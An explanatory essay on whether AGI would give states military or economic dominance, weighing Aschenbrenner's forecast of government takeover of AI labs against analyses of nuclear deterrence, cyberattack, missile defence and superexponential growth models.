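# Military or Economic: How AGI Would Give a State Power, and Whether States Would Seize the Companies That Build It

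## The forecast that governments will take over AGI, and the two claims inside it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do nearly all the cognitive work that people do, at human level or better. Definitions vary. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, requires human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, use the most competent humans as the benchmark, which is a much harder standard to meet. Superintelligence is AI much more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, and Rendall and colleagues suggest the gap could be as wide as that between people and frogs. They cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform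 people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Experts' estimates have since moved much earlier, and a few researchers think AGI is already here.

A handful of companies, known as frontier developers or labs, train the most capable models. The American ones include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. No government owns any of these, but many people who expect AGI soon also expect governments to take them over, usually because they think AGI will decide wars. In 2024 the commission that advises the US Congress on economic and security relations with China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to get to AGI first, a reference to the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

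AGI could also make a state powerful by making its economy grow much faster than anyone else's. This economic claim is different from the military one and may call for a different kind of government. The best-known takeover forecast contains both claims.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner used to work at OpenAI, on a team that studied how to keep control of AI systems smarter than their supervisors. On 4 June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. The takeover forecast is in the chapter *IV. The Project*. He tells it mostly as a story, but the argument underneath has three premises and a conclusion:

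1. AGI is near. By 2027 or 2028, AI agents start to automate software engineering and other office jobs widely, and by 2030 there is superintelligence.
2. AGI, and the superintelligence that soon follows it, decides military competition. A lead of a few months could settle a war.
3. The state recognises this. Scientists, executives and officials gradually come to agree about what is coming, probably with help from some frightening demonstration, such as an AI system that hacks critical infrastructure on its own.
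4. So the state takes charge, by about 2027 or 2028.

He presents this as a prediction that holds whether or not anyone likes it. Critics have disputed the timing most. For example, Kannegieter (2024) argues in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the case that AGI is imminent rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny.

Aschenbrenner cites two precedents for the claim that the state will wake up. One is March 2020, when the United States went within weeks from near-indifference about Covid to shutting down, and Congress appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. The other is the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard saw that a bomb was possible years before most of his colleagues, but officials made Enrico Fermi wait months for only $6,000 in research funding, and the full-scale American effort didn't begin until December 1941. In both cases the government acted late and then very abruptly.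 That is a fair reading, but it makes the forecast hard to test, because a government that seems to be doing little in 2026 is what Aschenbrenner would expect to see shortly before it does a great deal.

Even if AGI decides wars, it doesn't follow that the state will take charge of it. Armies can't fight without steel, electricity or computers, and they mostly buy them. Aschenbrenner gives several further arguments. He says that start-ups can't protect their secrets from Chinese espionage, and that a chief executive shouldn't have sole command of what will be, at least at first, the most powerful weapon in existence. He also argues that somebody has to make very hard safety decisions at wartime speed, hold a coalition of democracies together, and stop rogue states from building the same weapon.

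These arguments don't all depend on AGI being a weapon. The one about espionage, which he thinks might be enough by itself, would still hold if AGI's value were entirely economic. A spy who copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with a copy can run) gains the economic benefit as well as the military one. The argument about command is very strong if AGI resembles a nuclear arsenal, but loses most of its force if AGI is more like a power station.

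Aschenbrenner puts AGI in a category "more like nukes than the internet". He grants that it will have civilian uses, as nuclear physics did, but he expects national security to come first.

Aschenbrenner expects something milder than the word "takeover" suggests. He thinks the government might nationalize the labs and put researchers on the military's payroll, but that a "more suave orchestration" is more likely. The labs might have a relationship with the Defense Department like Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's, and might form a joint venture with the big cloud-computing companies and the government. The labs would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), Congress would find trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. He notes that this would be unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction, since companies make parts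 for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives three ways to set up a national project: nationalize the developers, start a separate government project, or form a public-private partnership. Aschenbrenner's Project is a partnership, though companies might not be able to refuse to join.

So far most of this hasn't happened. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a scorecard of his predictions, found that by May 2026 the labs had not merged and Congress had not appropriated the trillions, although defence contracting had grown. In December 2026 the leading American developers are still privately owned, though the government buys from them and has arranged early access to some of their models. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, judged in November that a seizure may be unlikely any time soon. By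 Aschenbrenner's dates, there are about two more years for his forecast to come true.

### Weapons and growth

*The Project* describes the power of superintelligence as ranging "from developing novel weaponry to driving an explosion in economic growth". An earlier chapter, *IIId. The Free World Must Prevail*, opens by saying that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage". Aschenbrenner thinks growth could plausibly reach tens of per cent a year once robots can do physical work, so that within a decade at most the leaders' economies would dwarf the rest. Compound growth could produce such a gap, since an economy growing at 20 per cent a year would, after ten years, be more than four and a half times the size of one that started at the same size and grew at 3 per cent.

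But he treats the growth mainly as a source of weapons. The robot factories matter in that chapter because they could produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. When he discusses civilian uses for their own sake, in *The Project*, he leaves them to private firms. Boeing built the B-47 and B-52 bombers with the military and then used the technology in the 707 airliner, and he expects AI companies to do something similar once the dangerous early period is over. His case for the state taking charge therefore rests almost entirely on the weapons.

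AGI could give a state power through a military channel, meaning weapons, intelligence and operations that win or deter wars, and through an economic channel, meaning economy-wide automation and faster growth. A state could have one without much of the other. It might hold a devastating cyberweapon while its economy grew at the usual rate, or it might become several times richer than its rivals with fairly ordinary armed forces.

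OpenAI staff make a similar distinction. In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) treat deterrence and the use of force separately from the resources that support national power. Their third heading, how well states understand their rivals and keep their own secrets, mostly belongs with the military channel. They interviewed Pat Fitch, a deputy director at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Fitch gave a purely economic example of what a country might do with a lead in AI. It could work quietly until it had fusion power on the grid or a $500 electric car. Such a country, Fitch said, "can own the economy of the world".

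Pruet and colleagues also argue from history that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic shifts have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons have. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, keeps improving, is used almost everywhere and prompts further inventions. Their examples include the marine chronometer and the telegraph. Clockmakers developed the chronometer for merchant shipping, but it then let European navies reach places that had been safe from them. The telegraph let governments command distant forces almost as events happened. The argument calls for a little caution, since OpenAI would presumably rather have governments compare its technology to electricity than to a bomb. The examples also don't fit the claim neatly, because both inventions affected the balance of power partly through their use by navies and armies.

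Mitre makes a similar but not identical distinction between "wonder weapons", such as a cyberattack so complete that the victim can't retaliate, and "systemic shifts" in the instruments of national power. With systemic shifts, he says, adopting a technology well has historically mattered more than inventing it. Yet most of his examples of these shifts are military, such as whether it gets easier to hide forces or to find them. A military advantage can come from slow, broad adoption as well as from a single secret breakthrough.

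*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) comes closer by contrasting AGI as a commercial product with AGI as an instrument of state power. It also repeats a warning against drawing a clean line between economic and military tools, because states often use each for the other's ends. That seems right about how governments behave, but one can still ask where the power comes from.

For the military channel to be the main source of power, AGI would have to give a state capabilities that rivals can't counter, and do so while the state still has its lead. Neither is certain. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that a nuclear state could protect its deterrent with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to beat. Armed forces also have to absorb what the labs give them. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that otherwise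 the technology is like a feast in front of someone whose jaw is wired shut. The weapons would also have to come before the industrial boom. If building the winning drone fleet takes a continent of robot factories, the state's power would come mainly from the economic channel.

The economic channel requires AI to replace labour across most of the economy, including physical work. Sceptics point out that new ideas still have to go through procurement and production, which may limit growth however capable the AI is. The gap between countries would also have to last, which it won't if rivals can buy or copy the same systems a year later. Finally, the leader would need several years of peace for its growth to compound, during which rivals would see it pulling ahead and consider whether to intervene.

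Pruet and colleagues describe two limiting cases for AI progress, one in which capabilities rise gradually as developers add resources and one in which they jump. The military channel depends heavily on a jump, which would make a lead of just a few months frightening. An economic lead could build up in either case.

Both channels also depend on excludability, the degree to which the holder of an advantage can keep others from using it.

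### How much control a state could take

State control covers any government power over a developer's decisions, from the terms of a contract to outright ownership. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an analysis from mid-2026, suggests that the word "nationalization" hides the questions that matter, such as who holds the model, who may use it and who decides when to release it. A government can get a say in all of these without owning anything. From weakest to strongest, the main forms are roughly these:

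1. Purchasing. The government is a customer. It can bargain over terms or take its money elsewhere, but the developer can refuse, as Anthropic did in early 2026 over mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.
2. Regulation and licensing. Rules can oblige a developer to report safety tests or guard its models. A licence goes further, because without one the company may not train or release the model at all.
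3. Export limits. The government decides which foreigners may have the chips, the models or access to them, and so closes off part of the developer's market.
4. A public shareholding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly floated the idea that leading AI companies give a US sovereign fund 5 per cent of their equity, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*. In late October such proposals had yet to come to anything, as Hornstein, in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*, noted.
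5. Compelled service. The Defense Production Act, a US law from 1950, lets the president control the distribution of materials, services and facilities. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes how a government project could use it to monopolise computing power, so that nobody else could train a frontier model. The companies would still belong to their shareholders, for whatever that was then worth.
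6. Seizure. The government takes ownership or command of the developer.

The order fits strong versions of each form better than weak ones. A strict licensing regime would constrain a company far more than a 5 per cent government stake, which brings in dividends but gives the government control over very few decisions.

Seizing a company is also more complicated than it sounds. The US Constitution lets the government take private property if it pays "just compensation". Porcaro imagines a company with 100 million shares at $2 each. Taking all of it would cost about $200 million, but taking 51 per cent, which is enough to hire and fire the board, would cost $102 million. Anthropic's planned share structure separates control from economic value much further. One special share will let a trust appoint most of the board. Another, held by a company for the founders, will carry 50.1 per cent of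 the votes. Neither share has any claim on Anthropic's economic value, which the company hoped investors would put at $1.4 trillion when it listed on the stock market. Porcaro suggests that the government could take just those two shares and pay far less than the company is worth. Courts might well object, shareholders would sue, and the engineers could leave.

Those two shares would suit a government worried about a weapon, because they give it control of the company but no profits. Altman's 5 per cent would give it some of the profits and hardly any control, which makes more sense for a government that expects AGI to matter through economic growth and wants the public to have some of the money.

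## How AGI could win or deter wars directly

Aschenbrenner's main evidence that AGI could decide wars is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. Attackers normally want three to five times as many soldiers as an entrenched defender. The American-led coalition barely matched the Iraqis in number, but it won the ground war in 100 hours. *The Free World Must Prevail* reports that the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died and Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to the coalition's technological lead of 20 to 30 years, which included guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights.

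He expects superintelligence to squeeze a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would be worth at least 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, about the lead the coalition had. Six months would be worth only five years or a bit more, and five years of better equipment doesn't usually win a war in 100 hours. So his bolder claim, that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, also depends on AI going from roughly human level to far beyond it within those months, and on the first superintelligent systems being able to do something devastating before anyone had built much with them. The 1991 war also differed in two important ways: the coalition's trained crews already had their weapons, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

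In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for instance with next-generation drones or a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would defeat nuclear deterrence too, leaving rivals at the winner's mercy, as the Aztecs were at the Conquistadors'. Aschenbrenner predicts a strategic monopoly. Writers who agree with him often speak of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology or other resources large enough to dominate all rivals. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call this outlook the "dominance doctrine" and point out that it assumes the winner can control its own superintelligence.

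Nuclear deterrence works as long as enough of a country's weapons would survive an attack to devastate the attacker. Strategists call this a secure second strike, and *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) gives it much of the credit for preventing total war between the United States and the Soviet Union. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, discussed how AI might undermine second-strike capability. According to Lalwani, an attacker could destroy all of the other side's weapons at once, stop orders from reaching them, or shoot down any that are launched.

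### Cyberattack

A disabling cyberattack needs less hardware than most of the other routes, so it best suits a state with a lead of months. The AI would find flaws in an adversary's software and write the code to exploit them, on a scale that no human team could match. Mitre asked senators to consider how a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of people, would affect the balance between attack and defence. Even his "wonder weapon" would only stop the victim from retaliating with a cyberattack, and the victim might still have missiles.

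Nuclear forces are a much harder target than power grids. The American network for commanding them has more than 150 systems, from infrared satellites that spot launches to airborne command posts, and some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground. An attacker would probably have to get into many of these systems and stay there unnoticed until the attack. Winter-Levy points out that the attacker could not rehearse safely, because a test on the real network could look like the start of a nuclear attack, and a simulation would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of very secret systems. Even cutting communications might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter in which the prime minister may have told the commander to fire if an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union had a system, Dead Hand, that was supposed to retaliate automatically if its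 leaders were dead.

James Fearon argues that a cyberattack on nuclear command systems would do only temporary damage, so the attacker would still have to bomb the weapons or overthrow the government. States can also isolate their nuclear systems from outside networks more rigorously than they do now. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, which came out of a project by the RAND Corporation and Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania.

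So far cyberattacks have done much less damage than people feared. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, notes that none has disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia has both the skill and a strong motive. But those attacks were mostly the work of human hackers, and AI models have become much better at finding flaws. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, cites Anthropic's Mythos model as a demonstration. Yet even Pimpale, who thinks AI could defeat nuclear deterrence, considers it unlikely that anyone could hack a launch-warning system outright. He expects attackers to confuse the system, slow it down or make its operators trust it less.

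A cyber lead could also disappear quickly. Once the other side has a comparable model, it could find and patch the flaws in its own systems, and the attacker's stock of secret exploits could lose much of its value.

### Finding hidden nuclear forces

Submarines and truck-mounted missiles survive because an attacker doesn't know exactly where they are. AI could help an attacker find them by combining faint, noisy data from many sensors. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review, and China parades its missile trucks through Beijing, which provides many pictures for training a model to recognize them. If AI narrows down where a truck could be, an attacker needs fewer warheads to cover the area.

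This is one of the more worrying possibilities, because it needs little new hardware and the other side might not notice that anything had changed. Even a short lead might be enough. RAND researchers warned in 2018 that even modest improvements in tracking missiles could undermine a state's sense of security (reported in Government Executive, 2018).

Submarines are harder to find. Seawater blocks radar, the search area is tens of millions of square miles, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Pimpale proposes looking for them from space. In certain conditions radar satellites can pick up the wake of a moving submarine, and satellites with lasers could detect one within about 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. The satellites would detect submarines only intermittently, so underwater drones would then have to follow each one. The United States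 plans to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028, so the whole system is years away, and a rival could watch the satellites being launched.

The defender's countermeasures are often cheap. Mobile launchers can hide under netting, move at night or under cloud, and travel among decoy trucks. A navy can play recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers. Fearon passes on a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters can't reach them. None of these measures requires AI as good as the attacker's.

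An attacker has to find almost all of the other side's nuclear weapons at once, since one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. For some of the period from the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, but it was never good enough to have helped disarm the Soviet Union in a single strike.

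Edward Geist of RAND goes further and argues that combining all the sensor data may be computationally intractable, however good the AI is. Winter-Levy isn't sure about going that far. But the case against a disarming strike doesn't depend on Geist being right, because the attacker can't run a test and so can't know whether the system has missed something.

### Missile defence

A country that could shoot down every missile wouldn't need to find them before launch. Aschenbrenner points to Iran's attack on Israel with about 300 missiles, of which the defenders reportedly intercepted 99 per cent. He imagines robot factories building thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

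Intercontinental missiles travel at around 20 times the speed of sound, arrive within half an hour, and can release decoys that look like warheads to radar and heat sensors. Winter-Levy says the United States is talking about spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's arsenal, but definitely not Russia's. AI could predict trajectories, help tell warheads from decoys and design lighter interceptors. But much of its training data would come from rivals' missile tests, and rivals who know that can stage misleading tests.

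Pimpale replies that most of these obstacles are about money. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defender loses the spending contest. But if AI does most of the leader's engineering, and its interceptors cost $100,000 while the rival still pays $1 million per missile, the leader can outbuild the rival. This is probably the best argument on Aschenbrenner's side, because it needs no exotic weapon and explains why the countermeasures that have protected nuclear forces for decades might stop being cheap compared with what they have to counter.

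Pimpale forecasts that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold, but the example requires a hundredfold cut. After a tenfold cut the interceptor would cost $1 million, the same as the missile, and decoys cost less than either. Even a tenfold cut looks ambitious. Research, development and overheads make up between half and 70 per cent of spending at Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, two launch companies whose accounts Pimpale uses. If AI did all of that work for nothing, total costs would fall two- or threefold, and the rest of the saving would have to come from production and components. Pimpale gives a good example of how that could happen. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000 and contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

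A perfect shield against missiles wouldn't stop a bomb that arrives some other way. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, and Fearon thinks American missile defence is part of the reason. States could also smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy's cities in advance. Ukraine has already smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields.

Missile defence would therefore bring dominance only if the leader stayed well ahead in AI for the years it took to build the system, and its rivals found no way round it.

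### Autonomous drones

Almost all the attacks Aschenbrenner describes rely on drones. Mouse-sized drones could infiltrate enemy territory and sabotage nuclear forces, small swarms could threaten opposing leaders and their families with instant death, and billions of drones built in robot factories could overwhelm armies. AI would pilot and coordinate the drones and would probably help design them, but someone would still have to build them in enormous numbers. Armies can test drones in exercises and smaller wars, which they can't do with a nuclear first strike.

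Drones have already helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold off Russian advances. In Ukraine, both sides soon responded with jamming and nets, and Weisiger expects AGI to prompt countermeasures too. Firepower in a war between advanced armies is so intense that no system survives for long near the front, and any system that gives one side a big advantage becomes the obvious target. An army with brilliant drones would have to keep replacing them, so its strength would depend partly on how fast its factories could build them.

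Better drones don't obviously help the attacker, either. Troops have to cross ground to take territory, which exposes them. Fearon therefore guesses that once both sides have AGI, it will mostly favour defence. The danger comes earlier, when only one side has it. For example, China might use much better targeting to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. The advantage would only have to last through the opening of the campaign, but China would need the missiles in place beforehand.

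### Planning and command

AGI could also help a military make better and faster decisions. Weisiger is sceptical that better decisions can achieve much, because opponents in a war try hard to be unpredictable. If a general chooses where to attack by tossing a coin in private, as in an example of Fearon's, no AI can predict the choice. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on fooling the Allies about where the main attack would come. If French and British generals had realised this sooner and sent forces towards the Ardennes, they might have surrounded the attacking army. An AGI might have told the German generals that this plan was their best option, but the plan would still have been risky.

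Speed is more promising. An AI that coordinates thousands of weapons faster than people can react could break through defences that would stop a human-led army. Weisiger accepts this but thinks many of the benefits of speed will come from AI well short of AGI, in which case the first country to reach AGI would gain less from it.

Besides computing, this route requires sensors, secure communications and weapons that respond to the system, and commanders have to practise with it. A new military AI would probably have blind spots that a motivated enemy could find. According to Government Executive, RAND's workshops also raised the possibility that commanders would launch strikes on the advice of AI assistants that had received false information. How long the lead has to last depends mostly on how long the armed forces take to change their doctrine and organisation, which they have to do before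 they can use the system well.

### Nuclear weapons and the limits of victory

An attacker who wanted a strategic monopoly would need several of these capabilities together, and they would all have to work the first time. Fearon argues that without such a monopoly, even an enormous advantage in conventional forces doesn't let a state conquer a nuclear rival. He compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, decided by size, strength and skill, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can win even if it is weaker. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 7 per cent of America's, and the combined economy of South Korea and America is about a thousand times as large as North Korea's. Yet they can't safely invade it, and they haven't been able to make it give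 up its nuclear weapons.

This objection depends on how much damage a leader would accept. Many academics think that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would be close to pointless, because the remaining 10 per cent would devastate the United States. But American policy has long been based on damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If AI could reduce the likely retaliation from 300 warheads to five, some presidents might consider a first strike more seriously, or at least make more credible threats. Pimpale adds that very accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions and so weaken the moral taboo.

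The president would still have to believe that such a system worked. Lalwani imagines an adviser telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100 per cent certainty. To act on that, the president would have to launch hundreds or perhaps thousands of warheads, relying on a system that nobody had been able to test. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for several years after 1945 and didn't use it against the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders didn't think the public would accept it.

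The objection is weakest if AI improves very quickly. Winter-Levy thinks the crucial question is whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than the threatened state can adapt. Decoys and netting are cheap, but the government still has to decide to buy them. If an AI goes from below human level to far above it in a few weeks, or if the government is slow to respond, its forces could be vulnerable for a time. Lalwani agrees that such a fast takeoff could change the calculation. The case for deterrence is therefore strong if the threatened state gets a few years' warning, but much less certain if it gets a few months.

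Fear of a first strike can be dangerous even if the strike would fail. Rendall and colleagues warn that this fear could make states quick to fire in a crisis. The RAND and Perry World House contributors disagree about the implications. Karl Mueller stresses that leaders will act on what they believe AGI can do, whether or not they are right. Miles Brundage thinks a state that expects to lose its deterrent may feel it has to strike first. Sarah Kreps sees more danger in a long period of uncertainty before AGI, and thinks faster and more open progress might be safer. Countermeasures also carry risks. Trucks that drive faster have more accidents, and a government that fears losing its communications may let junior officers decide when to launch.

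Subnuclear dominance looks much more likely than a strategic monopoly. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and a state with AGI might defeat their armed forces easily. Its political gains are less clear. The United States was far superior to its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but lost both wars. It defeated Iraq's army in 2003 but couldn't impose the government it wanted. Weisiger thinks AI might make occupation harder, since people who suspect that every friendly message is machine-made propaganda may resist more stubbornly. A state with millions of robot police might not have this problem. Aschenbrenner expects dictators to use such forces at home, and they could presumably use them abroad too.

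### What the state would need to control

If AGI does win wars in one of these ways, the state would have good reason to keep the method secret. Cheap countermeasures work only if the defender knows what to counter, so a software flaw or a way of tracking missile trucks is much more useful before the other side learns of it. The state would also want exclusive use, because a company that sold the same capability abroad would arm rivals or help them protect themselves. And it would want to control when the weapon is used, because using it could start a war.

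These demands apply to particular capabilities, such as breaking into military networks or locating submarines. So the government wouldn't need to own the part of the business that sells AI to accountants and hospitals, or take its profits. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists as an open research question which capabilities a government will want to control alone and when developers might produce them.

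Military and civilian AI may be hard to separate in practice. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also wrote for the Kreps and colleagues volume, point out that the two are often functionally identical, whereas nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and facilities that others can observe. They propose that leading states and companies agree to make military systems recognisably different, for instance by running them on distinct hardware. A government could then command the military version and leave the civilian one alone. If the same weights can be used both to do someone's accounts and to disable an air-defence network, the government would have to decide who may run them and for what. Such control would be closer to a strict licence than to a defence contract, but it would not amount to ownership.

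How much of this a government should want also depends on how large the first mover's advantage is. Weisiger thinks it is fairly small, and concludes that there is little reason for great secrecy or a headlong race. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should focus on avoiding disaster whoever reaches AGI first, by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. A government could do most of that without taking control of a lab.

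## How faster growth could become dominance without a war

A country could also dominate its rivals without attacking them, by growing until their economies were tiny next to its own. Ordinary growth doesn't create such a gap. In recent history economies have grown roughly exponentially, by a similar percentage each year, doubling about every 30 years. If the American economy is eight times the size of Britain's and both grow at the same rate, it will still be eight times the size in a hundred years.

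AGI might break this pattern because it would let a country buy more labour. Today a country that gets richer can build more factories, but its workforce grows only about as fast as its population. If AI systems and robots could do nearly all the work, some of the extra output would pay for more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output, and so on. The growth rate itself would keep rising, which economists call superexponential growth.

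Tom Davidson works out what this would do to the balance between countries in the research group Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He uses this equation:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Here Y0 is the size of the economy at the start, t is time, and k sets how strong the feedback is. The equation comes from assuming that an economy's growth rate is k times its current size, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If k is 0.01, time is in years, and two economies start at 25 and 20, the larger initially grows at 25 per cent a year and the smaller at 20 per cent.

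| Year | Leader | Follower | Leader's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 20 | 56% |
| 2 | 50 | 33 | 60% |
| 3 | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| 3.9 | 1,000 | 91 | 92% |

The equation gives the leader infinite output in year 4, so it must stop describing any real economy before then. But the argument doesn't require infinite output. Davidson thinks output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly everything, and that it could double in weeks with the best possible technology.

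The follower in this example stays exactly one year behind the leader, reaching 100 in year 4 and 1,000 in year 4.9. Its share collapses because the leader fits more and more growth into that year. If growth eventually hits a ceiling, the follower will reach it a year after the leader, and the two will be level again. For its dominance to last, the leader would have to use its year ahead to do something the follower couldn't undo.

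A country that grew faster than the others could turn its wealth into military power. It could also claim resources that nobody owns yet, especially in space, as Davidson discusses. Only about a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that took most of the rest while it was ahead could stay ahead permanently. He isn't sure that a country with 60 per cent of world output could take much more than 60 per cent of the solar system, since other countries would see what was happening and want their share.

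### Trade and the need for half the world

The equation treats each country as growing on its own, but countries that trade freely with each other grow more like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it tried to outgrow the rest of the world alone, the countries that produce the other three-quarters could keep trading with each other, and the equation implies they would outgrow the United States. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else.

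He thinks the United States could become dominant through growth, and compares AGI with the industrial revolution, when Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold. American output is now about a third of the rest of the world's. If that ratio rose eightfold, the United States would produce a little over 70 per cent of world output. The same rise would give China, which starts from about 20 per cent, two-thirds.

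This comparison seems generous, because Britain's eightfold rise took four centuries, from 1500 to 1900, and started from only about 1 per cent of world output. It is good evidence that an early industrial lead can greatly increase a country's weight in the world, but it left Britain with about 8 per cent of world output, nowhere near half. A small share is also much easier to multiply by eight than a large one, since a country that already has a quarter of world output can at most quadruple its share.

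A bloc could reach the threshold more easily. The United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce just over half of world output. They would all have to stay in, though, because without Canada the rest would produce slightly less than half.

No country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, knows how to build. If the United States suddenly stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could build more of these machines. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut everyone's output to a third. But if the United States had more than half of world output before the break, it would still have more than half afterwards. It could also cut its ties gradually, or use the threat of a break to get trade terms that let it keep pulling ahead. And if its economy were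 doubling every year, or every week, it would soon make up the loss.

That reply works better late in the process than early. Losing a few months of growth matters little to a country whose economy already doubles every year. But a country that is only beginning to speed up would suffer the full loss from breaking with its suppliers, and would have to trust that the very fast growth was coming.

A bloc also faces a political problem. If 51 of 100 equal members can band together to outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresee this might refuse to form the bloc. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country wouldn't have the problem because its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away. He is much less sure that his argument holds up against another objection, that rivals would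 copy the leader's technology.

All of this requires a country to care more about its share of world output than about its income. Many trades that would make Americans richer would also help foreigners grow. American firms would want to make those trades, so the government would have to stop them. That gives more reason to expect export limits than the seizure of a lab.

Davidson also asks whether a single company could outgrow the world, which would give its government a much stronger reason to step in. He supposes that a company has a monopoly on the best AI and buys $1 trillion worth of factories and machines. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion worth. To overtake it within nine months, before a competitor catches up, the company would have to double its number of machines every month. Davidson estimates that doubling them would take about a year just after AGI arrives. He later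 decided that the company's chances were better than this suggests, because its AI might have improved itself well beyond AGI by the time it had to win this race. He still considers success unlikely.

### The RAND model

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, builds a fuller model that includes forces pulling the follower back up as well as forces pushing the leader ahead. Tobias Sytsma is an economist at RAND. A decisive economic advantage, in this sense, is an economic lead that feeds on itself until rivals can no longer catch up. There are two blocs, a leader and a follower, and the model tracks four gaps between them:

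- technology, or how good each bloc's AI is
- deployment, or how much AI labour each economy actually uses
- hardware, meaning the chips, data centres and power that run the AI
- capital, meaning other machines and buildings.

The gaps are in logarithms, so a gap of zero means the blocs are equal. The income gap is 0.3 times the capital gap plus 0.7 times the sum of the technology and deployment gaps.

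These gaps affect each other. Better AI spreads further through the economy, and wider use produces data and experience that improve it. Higher income pays for more hardware, which allows more deployment. Meanwhile, the follower copies technology, the leader's market becomes saturated, and hardware may run short. Whether a lead grows or shrinks depends on which forces are stronger.

Sytsma analyses four cases, depending on whether investment responds quickly or slowly to higher productivity and whether a shortage of hardware limits deployment. In the simplest, investment responds quickly and there is plenty of hardware. After the leader's initial head start has faded, the blocs converge if both of these conditions hold:

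λx + λz < 0

λxλz > βρ

λx and λz are the rates at which the technology and deployment gaps would change if neither affected the other. They are negative if the gaps would shrink. β is how much extra deployment improves the technology, and ρ is how much better technology increases deployment. Suppose both gaps would shrink at 20 per cent a year, so that λxλz is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is only 0.01 and the follower catches up. If they are both 0.9, the product is 0.81 and the gap widens without limit, even though neither advantage would last by itself. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel. If λx is positive, meaning that better AI makes it easier to build still better AI, the second condition fails automatically, because λz is always negative in the model.

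If hardware is plentiful but investment is slow, the same conditions decide the outcome. Slow investment delays the leader's gains without reversing them.

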